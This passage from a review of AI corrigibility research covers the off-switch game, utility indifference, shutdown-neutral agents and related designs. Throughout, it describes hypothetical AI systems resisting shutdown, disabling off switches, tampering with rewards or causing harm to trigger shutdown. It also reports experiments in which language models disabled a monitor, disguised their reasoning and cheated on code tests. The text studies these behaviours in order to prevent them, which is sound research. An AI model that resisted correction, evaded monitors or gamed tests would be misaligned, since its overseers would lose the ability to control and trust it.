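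The paper makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could do almost anything could also do whatever its goal required. But it means the prediction is more reliable for systems that people might have no second chance to correct than for the weaker systems they can safely study.

Nobody has measured a real system's incentive to weaken oversight. Clark says that hardware failure, competing agents and a lack of resources also threaten a system's chance of achieving its goal, and accepts that the threat of a human override could be negligible. Clark expects that threat to be close to zero for a well-behaved system that people rarely have reason to override.

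It is also unclear how many systems are settled. Clark suspects that most goal-directed systems will be, partly because standard training does nothing to make a system uncertain about its goal. But training with human feedback consists largely of people correcting a model's mistakes, which might teach the model to expect useful corrections. Clark admits that the evidence so far counts against the suspicion, because whether models show signs of protecting their goals depends more on how developers trained them than on how capable they are. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for settled systems that must keep running to achieve their goals. However, the size of the incentive is unknown even for those systems, and we cannot predict from it that every capable system will resist its overseers.

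## When uncertainty gives a system reason to defer

The claim that a system gains from weaker oversight applies only to systems that regard their goal as settled. Clark accepts that a system that is unsure of its goal can instead have an incentive to leave people in charge. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this idea in models called assistance games.

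In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

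Researchers also call assistance games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that achieve a given goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire and their mother barricades the door. A robot playing an assistance game would infer that she wants them to stay at home.

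### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. It wants whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
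- It can tell her its plan and wait. She either lets it go ahead, for a result worth U, or switches it off, for a result worth 0.

If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average waiting can't do worse than either of the other options:

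E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The expected value of acting is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. At p = 0.6, this is 2, compared with 0 for the robot switching itself off and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for waiting for a human who will allow the action only if it is good. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a rule that requires it.

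Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

This is more than 20p − 10 only if e is below 1 − p. When p is above one half, the robot's best guess is that it should act, and 1 − p is the chance that this is wrong. So the robot does better by waiting only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

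| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 5% of the time | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | never |

A robot in the last row has no doubts, so it gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, even if her judgment is perfect. If she might err, waiting makes things worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in another version of the game. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

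Their own model of human error is more realistic, because the person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value to her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if her decisions were random.

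Designers shouldn't make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Delay can also remove the robot's reason to wait. At p = 0.99, even a perfect judge improves the result by only 0.1 points, so the robot would do better to act immediately if waiting lowered the result by more than that.

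### Learning enough to stop deferring

As a robot learns by watching people, it may move from the top of the table towards the bottom. At first it will wait for someone who errs 39 percent of the time, but by the end it won't wait even for someone who errs 2 percent of the time. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, a system that has learned all it can from people has no more reason to defer to them.

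Losing the reason to defer does no harm if the system has learned the right thing. A robot that is correct 99 percent of the time would do worse by obeying someone who is correct 95 percent of the time. But people need an off switch most when a system has confidently learned the wrong thing, and that confidence removes its reason to let them use the switch.

A system might also resist before it has learned much, because uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information and it may have a better source than the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. With other sources, it might disable the switch, gather information and then decide. Suppose that, at p = 0.6, it could do this by studying records of her past choices, with a 1 percent chance of reaching the wrong answer. By the same formula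 as before, that is worth 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 points, compared with 5.5 for waiting if she errs 5 percent of the time.

Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. If the person's decision is no better than a coin toss (e = 0.5), then at p = 0.6 waiting is worth 1 point and acting is worth 2. A robot that can't resolve its doubt averages over the possibilities and acts. It has reason to defer only if people know something useful that it can't find out more reliably for itself.

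The Astral Codex Ten post illustrates the problem by describing an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it asks, and people say red. It then kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It is uncertain about human preferences, but not about whether people want paperclips.

Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that this example relies on a badly designed starting point. He argued that an AI should begin with a wide range of possible human preferences, including the true ones. It would then act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even observing could do harm, for example if the AI was blocking a railway line, so it would have reason to check that people didn't mind. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He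 added that the system can also foresee that moment and protect itself in the meantime.

The post identifies their main disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell's argument works if evidence can always correct the model, but otherwise uncertainty provides no protection against the remaining error. Russell adds that a small error might not matter, since an AI that achieved 99.9 percent of the possible value would still do far better than people could alone. That is true if the error has only a small effect on the results, but the agent in the railway example agreed with people about three outcomes out of four and still chose the crash.

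### Obedience and wrong models

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Milli and colleagues proved that, if the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best possible robot with a correct model of her does better than an obedient one, but only by disobeying some orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

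The robot's model of what the person wants might be wrong, however. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features of each action. Robots that left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, designers give robots richer models and make them err on the side of obedience.

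They also tested a trial period in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether its model, given each order alone, would have chosen the same action. If the model often failed this check, the robot went on obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did not make the others worse in the long run.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that uncertainty about human preferences would not fix. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The robot considers the two values equally likely. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it scores the risky action as 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50.

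The faulty robot is as uncertain about the person's preferences as it should be. But both of its scores are higher than 1, so nothing she tells it can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. A faulty robot and the second set of preferences occur together in 5 percent of games, with a loss of 50 points each time, or 2.5 points per game on average. Nobody can win more than 2 points in any game, so the person should expect to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

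If the robot had to obey shutdown orders, the person could tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeyed. She would get 1 point from a working robot and none from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This works only if the robot can't find a way around the switch. Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

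Carey accepts that a trial period would stop a robot from carrying out a bad plan if its model of the world was sound. But a programming error could damage that model too. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot observes the person repeatedly choosing the good action, so its predictions appear perfect, and it then performs the bad one for ever.

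*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot should ignore a mistaken shutdown order. Milli and colleagues are right that disobedience can help if the robot's model is correct. But people also want an off switch in case the model is wrong, and Carey has the better argument for that purpose, because the switch should still work when the rest of the design has failed.

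### When the system doubts the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) starts from Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60 percent chance she will say yes, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does.

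Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer is above roughly 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking. The earlier robot in the second row of the table was also 90 percent confident, but it could tolerate errors up to 10 percent. Rob can tolerate fewer because a bad booking would leave Alice only 5 worse off on average, while a good one would leave her 45 better off, so a mistaken no does much more harm than a mistaken yes.

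Neth also separates learning from deferring, which means letting the person decide. A system can learn from her answer and still act against it. If a person who errs 5 percent of the time says no to the robot with p = 0.99, the robot's probability that the action is good falls from 99 to 84 percent, so it would still overrule her.

That would be reasonable if 0.99 were the right probability. Suppose the true figure is 50 percent. The robot still expects 9.8 points from acting and 9.4 from waiting, but the true expected values are 0 and 4.5. The off-switch game was supposed to free designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Neth objects that they must now correctly specify the robot's starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

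"Just as hard" is probably too strong. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct method is much easier than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be simpler than a full description of them. But designers would still have to get the rule right, and he denies that anyone knows a correct one.

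A system might refuse to learn even when information is free. The theorem that free information never makes decisions worse on average assumes that a system maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. A system may also refuse information if it suspects that its updating could go wrong, and exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems.

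Neth concludes that designers can prove a system will defer if they make strong assumptions, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions, and designers can prove very little from weaker ones. This refutes any general guarantee of deference, but not the claim that uncertainty often makes deference more attractive. Neth's reply to that claim is that misleading answers are common and that a single failure to defer could be irreversible.

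### Who knows what

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the person and the machine have different information. Russell is one of the co-authors. In one example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. The code is type A or type B, and the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system. The six combinations are equally likely. Only the assistant can see the type of code, and only the person can see the version. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

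| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. In the best joint plan, the assistant always asks, and she says yes only if the digit is 2. They average 1 point.

If the person can see the full version number, the best plan has the assistant defer to her less, even though she has more information. The assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. She can then infer from the question that the code is type B, so she says no to version 1.0, which avoids the loss of 5, and yes to the other versions. The average rises to 4/3.

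She is better off here, so the assistant hasn't misbehaved. But she would struggle to tell this assistant from one that skipped the question because it had a different goal. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what the assistant's question implies. Giving such a person more information can make the results worse, so an assistant might have an incentive to keep her less informed.

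An assistant can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows, and a more capable system is likely to be closer to that position. Full communication restores the case for oversight, because an assistant that can report everything it has observed can again always defer without loss. Partial communication may not help, since Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

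### Keeping the reason to defer

The worked example has understated Russell's case, because the good and bad outcomes were the same size. Suppose the bad outcome loses 500 points instead of 10, and p = 0.99. Acting is then worth 4.9, and waiting for a person who errs 5 percent of the time is worth about 9.2. Waiting remains better until her error rate reaches about 34 percent, compared with 1 percent before. Even a system with slight doubts therefore has good reason to ask before it does anything that might be disastrous, provided it recognises the danger.

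A system that never becomes certain keeps some reason to defer, but that reason can become very weak. At p = 0.9999, with 500 points still at stake, waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 0.5 percent of the time. How much doubt the system needs for deferring to be the better choice depends on what it could lose and how reliable its overseers are.

In the off-switch game, a robot that expects to do better by waiting for a human decision has a reason to protect its off switch, so it would use its intelligence to support oversight. This is an answer to premise 4 for systems of this kind.

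However, people would have to maintain the conditions that make it true. The system has to care about human preferences, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving it this aim is a difficult open problem. *Human Control* (2023) proves a related result about shutdown by assuming, among other things, that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the system knows what she has observed. Some conditions also become harder to meet as a system improves, because its overseers may not improve with it.

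It is also unclear how to build this kind of uncertainty into modern AI. The Astral Codex Ten post argued in 2022 that standard training had no natural place for it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes later progress with AssistanceZero, the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helped effectively in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But helping someone build a house there is a much easier test than accepting shutdown when the system thinks the person is wrong. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids relying on uncertainty by ranking deference above the task, so that the system defers however confident it becomes.

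## Designs that keep an optimiser correctable, and their costs

Uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction only while it thinks people may know better. Some researchers want a system that would accept correction even when it was sure people were wrong. They call such a system corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people responsible for it.

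### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a crude kind of correction, a button that shuts an agent down. They wanted a utility function that would make an agent behave as follows:

- It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or try to get somebody else to press it.
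- It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The shutdown problem is how to make a system shut down when people press its off button. This is easy for a simple program, which stops when its code runs a stop command. It becomes hard when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it.

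An obvious solution is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after somebody presses the button. But if the agent expects 10 points from its normal goal when nobody presses the button, and only 2 points for shutting down, it would have the incentive that Thornley's theorem describes, which is to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its normal goal. If it would get 20 points for being shut down, it would want people to press the shutdown button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do something harmful on purpose to make them press it. A reward of exactly 10 points removes the incentives to cause or prevent shutdown, but only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins the lottery and can then expect 50 points from its normal goal, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

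### Utility indifference

The reward for shutting down could instead change with the agent's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives its reward for shutting down plus a bonus:

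bonus = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

U_N is the agent's normal utility function, and U_S is the one that rewards it for shutting down. In the example, the bonus is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. After the lottery win, the bonus rises to 48. The agent therefore never has a reason to give up even a fraction of a point just to change the chance that somebody will press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent shuts down properly, because by then the bonus is fixed and only U_S can affect its choice.

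However, until somebody presses the button, this agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody ever would. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. With slightly more effort, it could make the machines halt safely when it shuts down. It won't make that effort, even if U_S heavily penalises machines that keep running, because the bonus rises to cancel the penalty. *Human Control* also points out that utility indifference does not make an agent prepare for a shutdown instruction, so the agent may build others that cannot be corrected.

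The agent may also try to get its own shutdown button pressed. Suppose it will receive 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it does nothing, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average score without a press would be 10, and the bonus would raise the score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

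Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the bonus might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the building site, because utility indifference works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. They also pointed out that shutdown is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a large project. Stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site safely could take days, during which part of the agent would have to keep running. They concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open.

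### Is corrigibility unnatural?

MIRI, where three of that paper's four authors worked, has since described corrigibility as "anti-natural". It argues that a system solves hard problems by finding ways round obstacles, and that an order to stop is one more obstacle. If so, training a system to be better at solving problems will also make it better at escaping its limits.

Soares and colleagues had already used similar reasoning against penalties for deception. An agent that would still gain from misleading people has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They think designers should instead build an agent that never wants to deceive people and so has no reason to look for ways to do it.

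This is a strong argument against penalties, but it doesn't show that every capable system will try to escape correction. A system's skill at getting round obstacles threatens oversight only if oversight gets in the way of its goal. A route planner may find an ingenious way round a closed bridge, but it doesn't try to stop the driver from changing the destination, because a change of destination doesn't lower its score.

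In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson shows how to turn this reply into a design. Hudson defines corrigibility more narrowly than Soares and colleagues did. Under this definition, a goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that people send through designated channels. Such a goal need not make the agent repair a broken safety measure, for example.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request half the time. The agent can refuse the request, or it can make a detour to press a button that prevents requests, which loses it 2 points. If its designers only forbid it to refuse, it will make the detour, because the detour earns 8 points and the direct route earns 5 on average.

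Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse at no cost, but to score each route as if the agent had refused and add a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 1 point, the scores are:

| Choice | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

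The agent now takes the direct route and accepts any request. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the agent performs as well as the original until someone sends a request. The result about performance assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has.

Another of Hudson's theorems partly supports MIRI. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions will let people interrupt those actions midway only if its goal scores the actions themselves and not their outcomes, so caring about outcomes does conflict with being easy to interrupt. But Hudson's agent can still plan as skilfully as one that cares about outcomes, because it scores each action using a prediction of how well that action would serve the original goal.

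The design has some of the same weaknesses as utility indifference. The agent plans as if it would refuse every request, so it has no reason to prepare for being stopped unless its original goal already rewards being easy to stop safely. The design also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests if blocking them doesn't hinder that goal. Hudson's extension to agents that build other agents assumes designers already know which actions create agents that resist correction.

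Hudson tested the idea on the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They had to write code that passed a series of tests, but could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the prompt described the corrigible version of the goal, they disabled it 1 percent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to almost none.

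The models still cheated in 92 percent of cases. That is consistent with the design, which changes how a system responds to oversight but not what it is trying to do. The experiment shows that current models can follow a description of a corrigible goal. It is harder to establish whether training could give them such a goal and whether they would keep it.

### Indifference to when the end comes

Thornley's design uses the exception to his theorem, an agent with no preference between stopping and continuing. Call everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown a trajectory. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, but never between those of different lengths. For example, it would rather write a good report than a bad one in an hour, but it has no preference between working for one hour and working for two, however good either report is.

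In this theory, having no preference between two options means choosing between them at random. Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, such an agent will be neutral, meaning that it never pays a cost to change how likely it is to be shut down at one time or another. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives an example in which an AI has to summarise a legal case. It can spend some of its time on a script that will probably keep it running for longer, but its summary will then be worse:

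| Choice | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just write the summary | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script too | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't, because the script would lower its score by 2 points no matter when shutdown came. For the same reason, it wouldn't take time away from its work to hide from its overseers or fight them.

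Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to behave like this by reducing their reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent goes through the same situation many times, and in run number i its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.81 if it chooses the short length again and by 1.23 if it chooses the long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much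 as it can.

Small agents trained in this way on simple grid puzzles learned to vary the length of their runs. On puzzles they had never seen, they also collected more of the coins available at each length than agents with an ordinary reward, scoring 0.74 out of 1 compared with 0.64 to 0.67. The ordinary agents did better on the training puzzles, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random stopped the other agents from memorising those puzzles.

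The same team also trained four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers had to repeat their first experiments on language models because the order in which they listed the options had affected the results. In the new experiments, the models chose when to be shut down and how good their work would be. The scale for shutdown choices runs from 0, for always choosing the same shutdown time, to 1, for choosing between two times as if by tossing a coin. The models scored 0.23 or less before training and between 0.65 and 0.88 after it. They still nearly always chose the better work.

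The researchers then tested the models on problems like the legal summary, which were unlike anything in this training. The models chose to give something up to influence the time of shutdown less often than models trained with an ordinary reward. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points, or 17 to 27 points when they had little to gain. This is encouraging, since the training taught the models nothing directly about such gambles. But the tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, and a model might act differently during a long task.

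Thorstad objects that the design sacrifices too much performance. He describes a grid puzzle that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. If one coin is reachable in two steps and two coins in five, an ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both. A neutral agent presses it only half the time and averages 1.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues give both agents full marks for usefulness because they compare each run only with the best possible run of the same length.

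If the longer run offered 101 coins instead of two, the neutral agent would still press the button half the time and would average 51 coins, 50 fewer than if it always pressed. There is no limit to how many coins it could lose this way. As a share of the most it could have collected, its loss can't reach half when there are two possible run lengths, but it can approach nine tenths when there are ten. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

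Cullen and colleagues accept this loss because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would prefer longer runs, and might resist shutdown to get one. They also don't expect agents to choose at random in ordinary use, where an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will stop. The theory predicts that the agent will then do its best work for every run length that might occur. In the legal example, it would lose only 0.4 points.

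That loss is hard to separate from the benefit, since the designers want to avoid an agent that sacrifices the quality of its work to keep running. But Thorstad is right that running for longer is often good. A neutral robot might not interrupt its work to charge its battery, even if its owner would want it to. Whether the design is worth that loss depends partly on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the design's supporters have not shown that resistance is likely enough to justify it.

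*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different problem, that the design may not even make agents corrigible. In one version of the theory, an agent adds up its expected scores for each possible length without weighting them by probability. Suppose that, after a shutdown command, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. It would give up 1 point in the almost certain case where it shuts down to gain 2 points in the case where it keeps running. It might therefore spend its last moments preparing for the case where it survives, though it wouldn't try to make that case more likely.

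### Deference before the task

Nayebi takes a more direct approach by scoring deference itself. He first proves that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every world of a certain kind. In these worlds, an agent can shut down and receive nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the highest genuine reward. Some disasters also have positive rewards because the designers made a mistake. An agent that maximises its total reward will refuse to shut down whenever it expects to gain by continuing, and will tamper with its reward whenever it can. In some of these worlds, it will also cause a disaster in order to reach something valuable beyond it.

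He therefore gives the agent five separate utilities and adds them together with very different weights:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights have to satisfy α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 and leave large enough gaps. If the task utility can't go above B or below −B, and c is the size of the smallest possible penalty for affecting the world, the gaps are

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

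α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

If B is 10 and c is 0.1, for example, the following weights are large enough:

| Utility | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | Waiting for a person's approval | −1 to 1 | 340 |
| U₂ | Keeping the off switch within reach | −1 to 0 | 300 |
| U₃ | Telling the truth | −1 to 1 | 220 |
| U₄ | Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 210 |
| U₅ | Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

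An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 340 = 680 points. It could gain at most 670 points from everything else, with 440 for truth, 210 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. It therefore always scores higher by waiting, however confident it is that the person is wrong.

Nayebi's design works because it rewards deference directly and heavily, and because the agent in his basic game cannot tamper with its reward. Using five utilities would not alone avoid the impossibility proof, since their sum is still a single number. Nayebi suggests fixing the five utilities permanently in the system, which would be difficult in a neural network that learns them from examples.

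Nayebi also calculates what happens if the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly. In a single round, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

Each Δ is the margin by which one kind of good behaviour beats the alternative. With the weights in the table, the margins are 10, 210 and 1. If the agent plans perfectly and its total score is never wrong by more than 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 4.4 percent. But the total score could vary by up to 1,650 points, so an error of 0.01 is extremely small. Larger weights would widen the margins, but they would also magnify errors in the utilities they multiply.

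The guarantee becomes much weaker over long tasks. If the agent values each round 10 percent less than the one before, Nayebi's limit for 50 rounds includes a factor of about 1,700. His proof also requires the designers to cap the agent's rewards when it cares this much about the future. The agent would have to learn its utilities almost perfectly for the limit to be useful on a long project. Nayebi proposes ways to measure each utility in a language model, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness, but his paper includes no experiments.

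Even a perfect version would use a lot of human attention, because it asks for approval every time it acts. That attention could easily be worth more than any points it gave up. Tired overseers might also approve almost everything, as Anthropic found with its programming agent, and Nayebi proves that corrigibility then gives no protection. Suppose an action is worth −2 to people, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer always says yes. A perfectly corrigible agent asks, gets approval and does harm. An agent that disables its off switch and does something helpful benefits people without being corrigible, so corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent.

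Nayebi restores the connection by assuming that the overseer stops the agent whenever stopping is better, and that shutting it down at the start would do no harm on average. Under these assumptions, using the agent doesn't leave people worse off on average. The assumptions are reasonable for an overseer with a few important decisions to make, but much less so for one who has to check every step of an expert's work.

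### Agents that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed breaking one of the five requirements by giving an AI the goal of being shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea as a safeguard against systems that turn out to be more capable than people expected.

In one design, the AI's main goal is to shut itself down quickly and with little effect on the world. If it can't, its second goal is to be helpful. Its developers keep it inside a fairly weak barrier, put an off switch just outside that barrier, and surround both with a much stronger one. An AI of modest ability can't reach the switch, so it does its work, but one that has become dangerously capable gets through the weak barrier and turns itself off. Developers could also promise to shut the AI down in return for good work.

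This design is safe only if every dangerous ability gives the AI an easy way to reach the shutdown switch. If developers worry that the AI might gain unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. The AI would then have no reason to use its new access for anything else.

The advantage of this design is that people don't have to notice the danger themselves, or bring themselves to switch off a profitable system. Developers already use tripwires to detect dangerous behaviour, but an AI might try to avoid them, whereas this one would seek them out.

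Conitzer has many doubts about the idea. The AI might shut itself down by destroying everything around it, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might also spend a long time preparing the world for its shutdown. Soares and colleagues worry about an agent that does harm so that people will switch it off, and that worry applies here too. Conitzer proposes making the safe way of shutting down much easier than any other, but he accepts that developers may not think of every dangerous ability.

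He sets out four assumptions that would together prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI:

- Every dangerous level of ability is above some lower level that is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a more capable one.
- That AI immediately chooses to shut itself down.
- The developers then stop building more capable AIs.

The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has an incentive to strengthen the inner barrier and try again. If it does this often enough, the barrier will contain a system that is dangerous in some other way. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that then finds a way to shut itself down.

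An AI might also waste effort trying to escape, though Conitzer thinks developers could design it to give up soon and start work. The larger drawback is that people can't use the AI's most dangerous abilities, because it switches itself off when it gains them. He recommends the idea only alongside other safeguards. That seems right, since the design could help if the other safeguards fail, but it relies on the AI having learned its unusual goal correctly.

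### Correction as the only goal

All the designs so far give the AI a task and add a way to stop it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose removing the separate task. Their AI's only goal is to empower its principal, a particular person or group, to guide and correct it. It does useful work because obeying instructions is part of being under the principal's control. For instance, if the principal asks it to draw cats, refusing would reduce that control.

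This design changes the usual argument about self-preservation, because the AI's reason to keep itself running as a tool for its principal disappears when the principal tells it to stop. The AI also has a reason to point out its own flaws and to ask for advice before doing anything that can't be undone.

Harms works at MIRI, but he and Potham are more hopeful than the claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural" would suggest. They think a roughly corrigible AI could become more corrigible over time, because it would help its principal find and correct its remaining flaws. An AI with a slightly wrong fixed goal would instead resist having it corrected.

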